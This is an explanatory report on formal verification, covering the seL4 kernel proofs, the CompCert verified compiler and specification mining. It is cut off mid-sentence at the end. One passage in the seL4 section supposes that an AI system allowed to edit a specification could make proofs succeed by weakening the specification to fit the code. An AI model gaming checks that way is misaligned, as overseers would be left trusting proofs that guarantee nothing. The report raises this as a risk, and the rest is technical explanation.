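The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does but not how. It is still exact about anything a program can observe, such as the binary format of arguments and how the kernel reports errors, and it uses 32-bit integers rather than whole numbers of any size. But it represents the kernel's internal data as sets, lists and trees, and where several results would be correct, it permits all of them.

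The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows the difference between the levels. At the abstract level, its whole definition amounts to this:

collect all runnable threads, pick any one of them and switch to it; or switch to the idle thread.

The idle thread is a placeholder that does no work. The executable specification replaces "pick any" with a procedure. The kernel keeps a queue of threads for each priority, searches the queues from the highest priority down, and switches to the first runnable thread it finds. If it finds a thread that can no longer run, it removes that thread from the queue. It switches to the idle thread only if the search finds nothing. The C code adds pointers and packs several facts about a thread into the bits of a single number.

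The abstract version is easy to understand but weak. It does not mention priorities or fairness, so a kernel could satisfy it while keeping one thread waiting forever, or while always running the idle thread. An engineer who depends on priorities has to read the executable specification, which is more than two and a half times as long. The C code also provably meets the executable specification.

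### Proof by forward simulation

To prove refinement, the team treated each description as a machine that moves from state to state, and used a technique called forward simulation. It starts with a relation R between the states of the two machines. R(σ, s) holds when the abstract state σ and the concrete state s represent the same situation. For instance, seL4 records which capabilities a program derived from which others. The abstract specification represents this record as a tree, while the executable one uses a linked list, and R has to state which lists represent which trees. The team then had to prove, for every possible step of the concrete machine:

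if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

Whatever the detailed machine does next, the abstract machine could have done something that corresponds to it. If the two also start in corresponding states, every run of the detailed machine matches a run that the abstract specification permits.

Suppose threads A and B are ready to run, A has the higher priority, and thread C is waiting for a message but is still in a scheduler queue. The detailed scheduler picks A. The abstract scheduler could have picked A, B or the idle thread, so there is a matching step. If a programmer forgot to check whether a thread can run, and C was at the head of the highest-priority queue, the detailed scheduler would start C. The abstract scheduler can never do that, so the proof would fail at that step.

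The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In all these models, a user program may change anything it has access to in any way, so the theorem also covers programs written by an attacker.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel call. One simple invariant is that no kernel object sits at memory address 0. A harder one is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists anywhere in the system, that thread must be waiting for a reply. The team proved that every kernel operation preserves each of more than 150 invariants. This took about 80 per cent of the effort in the first of the two refinement proofs.

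If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer. The C code also satisfies any precondition and postcondition that somebody proves for an operation in the abstract specification, so nobody has to analyze the C again.

### Debugging the specification by proving against it

The proof took about 20 person-years, roughly sixty times the effort of writing the abstract specification. Nine of those person-years went into general tools and libraries and eleven into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need about six.

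The team had written the specification in four months, but they revised it heavily during the proof. While proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one, they made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical bugs were missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation, and overconfident assumptions about what would be true at a given moment. The team also found simple typos, surprisingly many of them in the executable specification, even though they had tested it fairly well.

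The proof about the C code then uncovered 144 defects, about one for every 60 lines. Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had already found 16. None of the 144 was deep, because the programmers had worked from a detailed description that had already been through the first proof. They had mistyped something, misread the specification, or missed a place in the code that needed updating when the specification changed. In one case, the hardware used the value 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code tested for null instead. Many of these small errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

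During this stage, the team also changed the specifications. They added 34 limits of the implementation, such as the largest permitted identifier for an address space, because the kernel's users need to know them. Another 44 changes made the proof easier.

Proving works as a method of debugging because the two specifications describe the same kernel separately, and the proof can't succeed until they agree. When they disagree, a person has to decide whether to correct the design or the specification, because logic alone can't determine which is wrong. It is often possible to make a proof succeed by weakening the specification until it permits what the code does. The seL4 verification team settled such questions in discussion with the designers. If AI systems take over the search for proofs, as ARIA expects, the search may take much less than 20 person-years. Somebody would still have to make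 hundreds of these decisions, and an AI system with permission to edit the specification could settle all of them by weakening it to fit the code.

A proof also cannot find a mistake that the specification and the code share. Klein and colleagues wrote that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They accepted the point, and agreed that the proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. But they argued that people can reason about the abstract specification faster than the C code, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size when both are written in the same notation.

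That defence is fair, but a reader still has 4,900 lines of formal logic to read. Five years later, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) were more cautious in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They called specifications that fail to meet users' requirements "a universal hazard" of formal verification, and they did not think reading the abstract specification was enough to convince anyone that seL4 enforces security. They thought the best remedy was to state the users' requirements formally and prove that the specification meets them.

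### Integrity

The seL4 researchers chose two classic requirements from computer security. Integrity means that no program can change anything without permission, and confidentiality means that no program can learn anything without it. Both depend on a policy that sorts programs and kernel objects into groups and lists the rights each group has over the others.

Suppose a drone runs camera software from an outside supplier next to a program that holds the drone's encryption keys. The policy puts the two in separate groups and lets the camera software notify the key program, but not read or write its memory. The integrity theorem states that the policy authorises every change the kernel makes on a program's behalf. A right to write to a page permits changes to that page only, and a right to read permits none. So the camera software can wake the key program but can't alter the keys, whatever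 code it runs.

This would be of little use if the camera software could acquire rights beyond the policy as it ran. A companion theorem, authority confinement, rules that out. If all current rights are within the policy, they will still be within it after the next kernel call, and therefore after every later one.

The two theorems took 7.4 person-months, a small fraction of the effort behind the first proof. The team could prove them about the abstract specification, and refinement ensured that they also held for the C code.

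Both theorems have conditions, which in effect are instructions for setting up the kernel. The system must start in a state that matches the policy. The policy must not let one group pass its capabilities to another, and the program in question must not have complete control over a program outside its group. The theorems don't cover a program that needs such powers, for example to set up other programs, so someone has to verify separately that it does not abuse those powers. The theorems also don't show that the policy is sensible. If the drone's designer lets the camera software write to the memory that holds the keys, seL4 will follow the policy and let the software overwrite them.

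An integrity proof for a newer type of processor seems to have exposed a real problem. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, dates its functional-correctness proof for 64-bit Arm processors to April 2024 and its integrity proof to April 2025. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a defect that two people found independently during the integrity work. The kernel could undo a program's change to the timer of a virtual processor (a simulated processor on which a second operating system can run). If the earlier proof covered the faulty code, the specification must have permitted the fault. It is unclear from the release notes whether it did, because the fault could also lie in the handling of hardware registers, which the proof assumes to be correct.

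### Why confidentiality needed a stronger specification

Confidentiality is harder to state, because one can't see from a single run what a program has learned. The definition therefore compares two runs. Write s ≈ₚ t if the states s and t look the same to program P. Suppose program Q is running and the policy does not allow information to flow from Q to P. Leaving out some details about the scheduler, the condition is:

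if s ≈ₚ t, s → s′ and t → t′, then s′ ≈ₚ t′.

For the drone, if the key program runs for one step in each of two states that differ only in the encryption keys, the resulting states must be indistinguishable to the camera software. If the policy allows Q to inform P, the two starting states must also look the same to Q.

seL4 as it stood in 2009 did not meet this requirement. Its scheduler chose threads by priority across the whole system, so whether the camera software ran next could depend on whether the key program had urgent work. The team replaced this with a fixed rotation between groups of programs, called partitions, and kept priorities only within each partition. They had to change the code and the specifications and then repair the proof. The old scheduler had satisfied its specification perfectly well, because the specification allowed it to pick any runnable thread.

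That freedom caused a second problem. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a specification that requires a program to set a public variable to either 0 or 1. A program that sets the variable to 0 if a secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, satisfies this specification but reveals the secret. Similarly, a kernel could reveal a secret through its choice of thread and still refine the abstract specification. The team therefore wrote a second version of the abstract specification that fixes every choice whose result a program could observe. They also kept the looser version because it is simpler to reason about and allows other schedulers.

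The team also had to describe user programs more precisely. The original models let a running program change any memory accessible to users, an overestimate that was safe for proving that the kernel behaved correctly. To show that information couldn't leak between programs, they had to model exactly which pages each program could access.

This work took 40.7 person-months, only about half of which went into the confidentiality proof itself. Making the specification deterministic and repairing the older proofs took 18.5 person-months, and the new scheduler took 1.8. The specification had been good enough for functional correctness, but after four years of use it still turned out to be too weak for secrecy. The team found out what was missing by trying to prove the stronger requirement.

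The confidentiality theorem also places more restrictions on how people may use the kernel. seL4 does not fully isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so the theorem requires all interrupts except the timer's to stay off. Device drivers must therefore check their devices repeatedly. No partition may be able to destroy something it shares with another, because the other could detect the destruction and get information from it. The theorem treats the schedule as public knowledge. A system that breaks any of these conditions may still be secure, but the theorem does not apply to it.

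### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation, which now publishes the kernel and its proofs, lists the current assumptions behind the theorems in *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are as follows.

- The assembly code is correct. It amounts to about 340 lines on Arm processors and mostly handles entry to the kernel, exit from it, and direct access to the hardware.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
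- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Caches hold copies of recently used memory, and the proofs assume that the operations that clear or update them have no effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and leaves it in a consistent initial state.
- No device overwrites the kernel. Many devices, such as network cards, can write to memory directly without going through the processor, so the proofs carry over only if such devices are absent or somebody has verified their drivers.
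- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel.

The Foundation states that the last assumption is false. None of the formal models includes time, so the theorem does not rule out leaks to a program that measures how long an operation takes. The Spectre attack reads its stolen data through this kind of measurement. The theorem still holds for the channels in the model, which include all the storage inside the kernel.

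The proof is also weaker in its treatment of virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that separates programs from one another. It relies on conditions that make memory behave normally while the kernel itself runs. The team proved the conditions they had identified, but Isabelle did not check that they had identified all of them, although it would have elsewhere in the proof.

The first proof, in 2009, assumed that the compiler that turns C into machine code was correct. The team later built a tool that checks the compiled kernel against the C code, so on some types of processor, users no longer need to trust the compiler. The team chose this over using the verified compiler CompCert partly because seL4 breaks rules of C that CompCert's guarantee depends on. When they first tried CompCert, the verified kernel crashed immediately because the team's own instructions for linking the compiled pieces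 together relied on how the previous compiler behaved.

### Defects since 2009

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness or integrity defect in verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, over more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, engineers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the parts that rest on assumptions about hardware and compilers.

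The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a defect, rated critical by the Foundation, that could crash 32-bit Arm systems. It was present in every earlier version, including those with a complete functional-correctness proof. A program could map a page of memory and then remove the table that made the mapping work. If it then called the kernel to update the cache for that page, the kernel proceeded without checking that the mapping still existed. The resulting processor fault crashed the whole system. Many systems built on seL4 never give ordinary programs the capabilities needed to cause the crash, but any program that can create kernel objects from free memory could have caused it.

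The 2009 theorem implies that the kernel never crashes if the assumptions hold, but here one of them did not. The formal model assumes that cache operations can't cause a fault, so the proof succeeded without the missing check. This is the same kind of failure as in the Warsaw landing.

The same release fixed a leak between threads on some Arm processors. When the kernel switched threads, it did not properly save and restore a certain register, so one thread could overwrite a value that another had stored there. The Foundation described this as a limited compromise of integrity. It also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the code for switching threads is correct. A worse defect, outside the verified configurations, let two cooperating malicious programs on some Intel-type systems run any code they chose with the kernel's full privileges.

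In an earlier case, the kernel cleared memory for reuse, but on some Arm processors the change reached only the cache and not main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still see the old data. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) says this fault "breaks functional correctness" in one sense, because a page that should be empty may not look empty. The Foundation thought attackers were unlikely to benefit, because secure systems already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries.

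These reports are consistent with the claim of no defects only if the claim is read narrowly. A functional-correctness defect in verified code is a place where the code departs from its specification even though every assumption holds. The proof exists to rule that out, so a clean record mainly confirms that the proof checker and the formal model of C are sound, and either could have been wrong. The crash, the leaking register and the uncleared memory can still matter to users, but they don't count as defects of this kind because in each case an assumption failed. An error in the specification wouldn't count either, because the code would still match it.

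The seL4 Foundation warns that users may expect things of the kernel that none of the proved properties cover. It tests even verified code, partly to check that the kernel's interface behaves as its developers intended, which it calls "testing the specification".

The 2026 defects were in cache operations and the saving and restoring of registers, both of which Klein and colleagues had listed in 2009 as assumptions they had not proved. Listing them did not ensure that reviewers would find the defects. The cache crash remained in every version until 2026, although the Foundation says that people review these parts thoroughly by hand and that its tests cover them fairly densely.

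Engineers have since searched these areas more systematically. Their work on version 16.0.0 focused partly on validating assumptions. For version 17.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, developers audited the unverified code in verified configurations. The AI company Anthropic reported some of the issues this release fixed.

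## Formalising a published standard: the CompCert compiler

The seL4 team had to decide what their kernel should do before they could specify it. Compiler writers seem to have an easier start. A compiler translates a human-readable source program into processor instructions that should do what the program prescribes. For C, a published international standard defines what programs mean.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified with Coq, a proof checker now named Rocq. Ordinary compilers sometimes turn a correct program into faulty instructions, so what has been proved about the source code may not hold for the compiled program. According to the project's news page, in March 2026 CompCert became the first compiler whose use earned credit towards certifying critical flight software, for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

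To state that compiled code does what its source prescribes, Leroy and colleagues first had to define mathematically what each program does. A formal semantics does this by relating every program in a language to the behaviours it can have. They wrote one for C and one for the assembly language of each type of processor that CompCert supports, which are now PowerPC, x86, RISC-V and two kinds of ARM. CompCert's manual describes the semantics as mathematically precise renditions of parts of the C standard and of the processors' reference manuals. Sandrine Blazy, one of the developers, told ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that defining a realistic semantics for C was a first challenge.

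A semantics consists mostly of rules for single steps. In C, the expression `c ? a : b` means "a if c is true, otherwise b", so it needs one rule for each case. The rules of an assembly semantics describe how each instruction changes memory and the registers (small stores inside the processor). An assembly semantics has the same role as a world model in guaranteed-safe AI, because it predicts what the hardware will do with the compiler's output.

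### The theorem

CompCert's theorem concerns observable behaviour. This includes a program's input and output and whether it stops normally, stops with an error or runs forever, but not how much time or memory it uses. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled program, and S ⇓ B if S can execute with behaviour B. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, first considers requiring that both programs have exactly the same behaviours:

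for every B, S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B.

This is too strong. C often permits several orders of evaluation, and a compiler has to pick one. A compiler may also delete a division whose result nobody uses, and if that division was by zero, the compiled program avoids an error that the source contained. Leroy therefore uses a weaker condition, in which ∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "implies":

S safe ⇒ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

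A program is safe if none of its possible behaviours involves an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. If the source program is safe, it allows every observable behaviour of the compiled program. This is refinement again, with the source program as the specification. Anything proved about all behaviours of the source therefore also holds for the compiled program.

The seL4 team matched each step of the detailed description with a step of the abstract one. Leroy found the opposite direction easier, and proved that the compiled program can do what the source does. That is enough if the compiled program is deterministic, because it then has only one behaviour for given inputs and no other that could violate the theorem. The current compiler works in 15 passes, each with its own proof, and chaining these proofs together gives the full theorem.

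The theorem applies only when the compiler produces code. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified but be useless. Testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people care about.

### Working through some C

CompCert's manual includes this short program:

```
int x = 0;
int f() { return ++x; }
int main() { return f() - x; }
```

The function f adds 1 to x and returns the new value. C does not specify whether the program calls f or reads x first. Calling f first gives 1 − 1 = 0, and reading x first gives 1 − 0 = 1. The source therefore has two allowed behaviours, and the compiled program may return 0 or 1 but no other value. Leroy's first definition would have required the compiled program to be capable of both.

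Another example, shortened here, contains two operations that the C standard leaves undefined:

```
int x[2] = { 12, 34 };
int i = 65536 * 65536 + 2;
printf("%d\n", x[i]);
```

The product is 2³², which does not fit in a 32-bit integer. CompCert's semantics still defines the result as the remainder after division by 2³², so the product becomes 0 and i becomes 2. But the array's two entries are numbered 0 and 1, so `x[2]` does not exist. No rule in the semantics covers reading it, so the program is not safe. Once the compiled version reaches that line, it could print whatever lies next in memory, crash, or do something else, and the theorem would still be true.

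So somebody who wants the guarantee must first show that the source program never does anything undefined. CompCert does not do this for them.

### Why the C standard can't be copied into logic

The C standard is written in English prose and deliberately leaves many questions open. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the 1999 version has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. After any of these, a program may do anything. The standard also has 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options and need not choose consistently. In another 114 cases, such as the size of an integer, the result depends on the compiler and the machine.

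Anyone who writes a formal semantics has to decide whether to define these cases. If they leave an operation undefined, the theorem doesn't constrain how the compiler treats programs that use it. Defining it makes the theorem stronger but rules out some optimisations. Yang and colleagues report that several compilers evaluated `(x+1) > x` as true for every x, even though they computed the largest integer plus one as the most negative integer. The standard permits this because it leaves overflow undefined. CompCert's semantics defines overflow, so the comparison must be false for the largest integer.

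Such choices can affect security. In Google's Native Client, a system for confining untrusted programs, engineers reorganised some code and introduced the expression `1<<32`, which shifts a 32-bit number by 32 places. Because the result is undefined, the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing.

Regehr's *An Executable Semantics For C Is Useful* gives the example of `(*p1)++ % (*p2)++`, which increments two numbers and computes a remainder. The C standard leaves the behaviour undefined if p1 and p2 point to the same number, which depends on how the function containing the expression is called. According to Campbell's *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C* (2012), CompCert's semantics instead allows several results when an expression mixes reads and writes of one variable.

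An operation can also be undefined by accident. CompCert's semantics doesn't list undefined operations; an operation is undefined if no rule covers it. A forgotten rule therefore makes the specification too weak because, as Campbell points out, it exempts the compiler from producing correct code for legitimate programs.

Even careful readers of the standard can disagree. Yang and colleagues note that the 1999 text does not explicitly make the remainder of the most negative integer divided by −1 undefined, although most compilers treat it as undefined. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe the distinction between undefined and unspecified order of evaluation as rather complicated. They add that the standard has changed, partly to resolve contradictions, and that CompCert's semantics has changed to follow it more closely. People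 who try to formalise traffic rules for a self-driving car will probably have to make the same kinds of choices, without a list of what the rules leave open.

### Running the semantics as a program

Nobody can prove that a formal semantics agrees with an English document, but one can test it by running programs with known results. Campbell did this for CompCert. Its semantics defined which steps a program may take, but in a form that a computer could not run directly. Campbell wrote functions that compute the next step, proved in Coq that they agree with the original rules, and connected them to CompCert's parser. This produced an interpreter, a program that executes C instead of translating it.

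A simple program that called a function through a pointer failed immediately because one of the specification's rules checked for the wrong type. The compiler used the right check and translated the program correctly, but because of the faulty rule, the theorem had not covered such calls.

Another failure involved the conditional expression `c ? a : b`. In C, if a and b are numbers of different types, the program converts them to a common type. CompCert's rules required the chosen value to have the type of the whole expression already, so the interpreter stopped when one alternative was an 8-bit integer and the other a 32-bit one. The compiled version still worked, because CompCert handled both as 32-bit words. Campbell then tried an integer and a floating-point number, which the machine stores differently, and the compiler stopped with an internal error.

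In this case, the verified part of the compiler contained the same mistake as its specification, so the proof couldn't expose it. A later stage of the compiler rejected the program because the types didn't match, so the only harm was that the compiler refused valid C. Campbell found the bug by running the specification. The original program had passed when he tested the compiler.

Campbell also used tests from GCC, a widely used open-source compiler. These showed that the semantics lacked some conversion rules and did not set global variables to zero at the start. The semantics also left some comparisons undefined for pointers just past the end of an array, which the standard explicitly permits. Campbell found no mention of this omission in the documentation. The developers corrected the treatment of such pointers in March 2013.

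Leroy added a similar interpreter to CompCert itself. It stops as soon as a program does something undefined, and it can explore every permitted order of evaluation, which produces both results given in the manual for `f() - x`. A programmer can use it to check whether a particular run stays within the conditions of the theorem. Researchers can use it to check the semantics, though they still need to get the expected results from other compilers or their own reading of the standard. The interpreter tests only the semantics of C, not those of the assembly languages.

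### seL4 and CompCert use different versions of C

Compiling seL4's verified C code with CompCert does not by itself give a proof that extends from the kernel's specification to its machine instructions, because the seL4 proof uses a semantics of C written in Isabelle and CompCert uses another written in Coq. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, as saying that the team could not be certain that both make the same assumptions about C.

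Let K be the kernel's source code. To join the two theorems, somebody would have to prove that K is safe in CompCert's sense and that

for every B, K ⇓ B in CompCert's semantics ⇒ K ⇓ B in seL4's semantics.

The two semantics are written in different logics, so someone would first have to translate one of them. Safety is an even bigger obstacle. CompCert models memory as separate blocks, which a program obtains by declaring variables or calling the standard allocation function. A kernel manages the machine's memory itself, and seL4 breaks some of C's rules to do this. If K is not safe, CompCert's theorem gives no guarantee about the compiled kernel, even though both proofs are correct.

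In *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (March 2026), Heiser still called the ambiguity of C "a real problem". The seL4 team's tool for checking the compiled kernel avoids this problem by using the same meaning of C as their proof.

Proofs are easier to combine if they use the same semantics from the start. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of Vélus, a verified compiler for part of Lustre, a programming language for control systems. Vélus produces code in one of CompCert's intermediate languages and uses CompCert's semantics for that language, so its theorem can be combined with CompCert's.

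### Three years of random testing

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert in the same study that listed C's undefined behaviours. They built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. A compiler whose checksum differed from the others probably had a bug.

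This only works if each program has a single correct result. Csmith therefore had to generate programs that avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and don't depend on any of the 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. Most of the tool's complexity came from this requirement.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two open-source compilers they focused on. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

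The first wrong-code bug they found in CompCert involved this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0, which would happen if the compiler treated −1 as unsigned, making it a very large number. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which reads the C text and prepares it for the verified passes. Partly in response, Leroy extended the verified part to cover C's implicit conversions between types.

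Two further bugs were in CompCert's treatment of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, although the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold a number below −32,768. CompCert's semantics for PowerPC omitted this limit because the developers assumed that the assembler, the separate program that converts assembly language to machine code, would reject numbers outside the range. The assembler did reject this one, so no faulty program resulted. The semantics were part of the specification against which the developers had proved the compiler correct, so it is slightly misleading to say that the problem lay in unproved code.

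The researchers also found a handful of crashes. But after about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong-code bug in the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found none, and it had none of the bugs in optimisation passes that they had found in every other compiler. This is strong evidence that verification works for such passes, though only for programs Csmith could generate. At the time, these did not include floating-point numbers, strings, recursion, or function pointers, where Campbell later found an error in the semantics.

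John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, the second time with heavy use of inlining, which replaces calls to a function with a copy of its code. Neither run found a miscompilation by CompCert. Regehr also tested GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, with their optimisations turned off. They did almost as well, with one wrong result from GCC in the first run. With optimisation on, Regehr expected each of them to miscompile a few programs in a million. In a reply, Leroy said Csmith had found several cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. The theorem permits such failures, so only testing could find them.

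### CompCert's trusted base

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed all of CompCert's trusted base. According to the manual, the developers have proved about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms correct. The rest includes parts of the front end and the final assembly and linking. The preprocessor, which expands abbreviations in the C text before compilation, has no mathematical specification, so nobody can state a correctness theorem for it.

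The trusted base also includes Coq and the tool that translates the compiler from Coq into the programming language OCaml. Developers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, but Monniaux and Boulmé know of no miscompilation caused by either tool. They think it very unlikely that someone would accidentally trigger a Coq bug and believe a false theorem as a result. Academics devote much attention to removing such tools from the trusted base, but Monniaux and Boulmé suggest that this may not be the most pressing need.

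Two of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé list were in the front end. One of these broke a rule about which of two variables with the same name a piece of code refers to, so a program gave an array a size of 3 instead of 4. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, where unverified OCaml code expands compound instructions into real ones and prints them as text. One routine printed the operands of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. Another, which copies blocks of memory, silently produced wrong code on four families of processors because it tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same. They blame tedious code with many cases and a lack of systematic tests.

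Several other errors were in the specifications themselves. CompCert's semantics lists which registers each compound instruction overwrites, and on three kinds of processor these lists were incomplete. The compiler happened not to keep anything important in the unlisted registers, so its output was probably correct. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that relied on one of them, proved it correct in Coq, and shipped a compiler that produced wrong code.

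CompCert's *Release 3.5, 2019-02-27* (2019) corrected two similar mistakes in how the semantics described a PowerPC register and an x86 comparison. According to the release notes, the compiler's output was correct in both cases but "was proved correct against the wrong specification".

One such error lasted more than a decade. Barany's *A more precise, more correct stack and register model for CompCert* describes a lemma stating that any value written to any register can be read back unchanged. This implies that a 32-bit register can hold a 64-bit number. The lemma had been in CompCert, essentially unchanged, since 2006. Barany noticed it was false while trying to model a processor that combines pairs of 32-bit registers into 64-bit ones.

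Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that none of the problems they found was in CompCert's verified parts. As with seL4's clean record, this conclusion covers only departures from the specification, not mistakes in the specification itself, like the one Campbell found in the rules for `c ? a : b`.

More recent defects follow the same pattern. The release notes for CompCert 3.17, released in February 2026, list errors in how the front end handled `switch` statements and evaluated expressions during compilation. They also list a fault that sometimes made the compiler generate forms of memory access that 64-bit ARM processors don't support.

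The developers have gradually moved more of the compiler into the verified part, but each move requires more specification. CompCert's *Release 3.3, 2018-05-30* (2018) fixed wrong code involving bit fields, which pack several small values into one word of memory. Unverified code translated bit fields until 2021, when the developers gave them a formal semantics and moved them into the verified part. Monniaux and Boulmé found that the new semantics was too weak in one case. If a program sets a few bits in a word that it has not yet initialised, the semantics treats even those bits as undefined.

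Monniaux and Boulmé would look for remaining bugs mainly by testing CompCert's descriptions of processors against the actual machines. A formal model of ARM processors already exists, and its creators have tested it against ARM's validation suite. CompCert can't use that model directly, because CompCert's description of the processor is more abstract. Somebody would have to relate the two, and that still wouldn't cover the operating system and libraries that compiled programs run with.

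## Inferring specifications from code, execution traces and human behaviour

CompCert's developers had a published standard to work from, but most systems have nothing comparable. Nadimi and Zheng (2026) report in *AutoFlows++* that specifications for communication between the parts of a chip are usually missing, ambiguous, incomplete or wrong, and often go out of date as the design changes. Engineers who want to verify such a system may have to infer what it should do from its code or from recordings of its behaviour, which researchers call specification mining.

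Guaranteed-safe AI would need to infer specifications on a large scale. Among other applications, Dalrymple and colleagues propose using it to replace old software and hardware with verified versions, so that attackers have fewer flaws to exploit. The new version should do what the old code was meant to do, without its bugs. An AI system would infer the intended function from the old code and work out the details of the specification with stakeholders. But where the old code has a bug, its behaviour differs from what its programmers intended, and an AI system that reads only the code can learn only how it behaves.

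### Learning a protocol from recorded runs

Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, start from the assumption that a program which has passed some tests mostly behaves correctly, so its common behaviour is probably right. Their tool learns the order in which programs may call the functions of a library. One example is a server that communicates over a network through sockets, the numbered endpoints of a connection. A shortened recording of one run looks like this:

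```
socket() = 7
bind(7)
listen(7)
accept(7) = 8
read(8)
write(8)
read(8)
write(8)
close(8)
accept(7) = 10
read(10)
write(10)
close(10)
close(7)
```

The server creates socket 7, attaches it to an address and waits. Each call to `accept` opens a connection to one client and gives that connection its own number.

The tool first links each call to the earlier calls it depends on. For example, `bind(7)` depends on the call that returned 7. To find these links, it needs an expert's list of which calls change a socket's state and which only rely on it. The user then names a call of interest, here `accept`, and the tool collects the calls linked to each occurrence. This gives one short sequence for connection 8 and another for connection 10. The tool replaces 7 with x, and 8 or 10 with y, so that the two sequences can be compared. It also puts calls that could have happened in either order into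 a standard order.

A learning algorithm turns these sequences into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a call. The automaton permits a sequence if one can follow it along the arrows from start to end. The algorithm first combines the observed sequences into a branching tree, then merges any two states that have similar continuations with about the same probabilities. The states after one read and after two reads look much the same, so the algorithm merges them, and the automaton then permits any number of reads. Finally, the tool removes arrows that a run is unlikely to follow, since rare behaviour may be a mistake.

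The program that produced the recording has a bug that makes it return early under one condition, without closing socket 7. If that condition is rare, tests may never trigger it, in which case the automaton will require the socket to be closed. A verifier that examines every path through the program can then find the bug.

The merging step is a guess. Recordings with one, two and three reads fit the rule "any number of reads", but they also fit "at most three". More data does not remove this problem. Ammons and colleagues cite E Mark Gold's 1967 theorem that a learner that sees only permitted sequences can't be guaranteed to settle on the right automaton eventually, even if it sees all of them. The tool gets an answer by preferring small automata, which is reasonable but not evidence of what the library's designers wanted.

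A miner can also group calls or messages incorrectly. Socket numbers show which calls belong together, but the chips that Nadimi and Zheng study run many exchanges at once. Each message lists only its sender, receiver, operation, and whether it is a request or a reply. If two processors have both asked the cache for data and the cache then sends one request to main memory, the recording doesn't show which processor the request was for. If the miner guesses wrong, one exchange will look unfinished, and the miner may miss the real pattern.

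Ammons and colleagues tested their tool on programs that copy and paste text under X11, a windowing system for Unix. A manual states in English that a program taking control of the copied text must pass along the time of the event that prompted it, such as a mouse click. When they trained the tool on recordings from all the programs, it missed this rule because several programs broke it.

They then added the programs one at a time. An expert approved a specification mined from the first program, and the tool checked each new recording against it. If a recording failed, the expert decided whether to extend the specification or reject the recording. Of 16 programs, four passed without the expert's help. Six failed because the specification was still too narrow, and five because they broke the rule. Two of these had bugs, and the other three used the mechanism for a harmless purpose that the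 manual had overlooked. The final automaton had six states and nine arrows and closely matched the manual. The method worked, but only with an expert who could judge the recordings against a rule that somebody had already written down.

### Proposing rules and discarding the false ones

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that infers facts about values instead of the order of calls. Daikon has a list of templates, such as "x is constant", "x is never zero", "x lies between a and b", "y = ax + b" and "this list is in order". At chosen points in a program, usually the start and end of each function, it fills in the templates with every suitable combination of variables. It then drops any candidate that a recording contradicts.

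Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a textbook program that adds up the n entries of an array, using 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 entries with values from −100 to 100. Daikon found the textbook's postcondition, that the result equals the sum of the entries, and a precondition the textbook had left out, that n is the length of the array. But it also reported that n is always between 7 and 13 and that no entry is below −100. These are facts about the tests, and as preconditions they would rule out most legitimate uses of the program. Daikon no longer reported them when the researchers drew the arrays from a different distribution.

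Some candidates survive by luck. To filter these out, Daikon calculates how likely it is that a pattern would appear by chance. Suppose x is equally likely to take any of r values, one of which is zero. The probability that s samples all miss zero is

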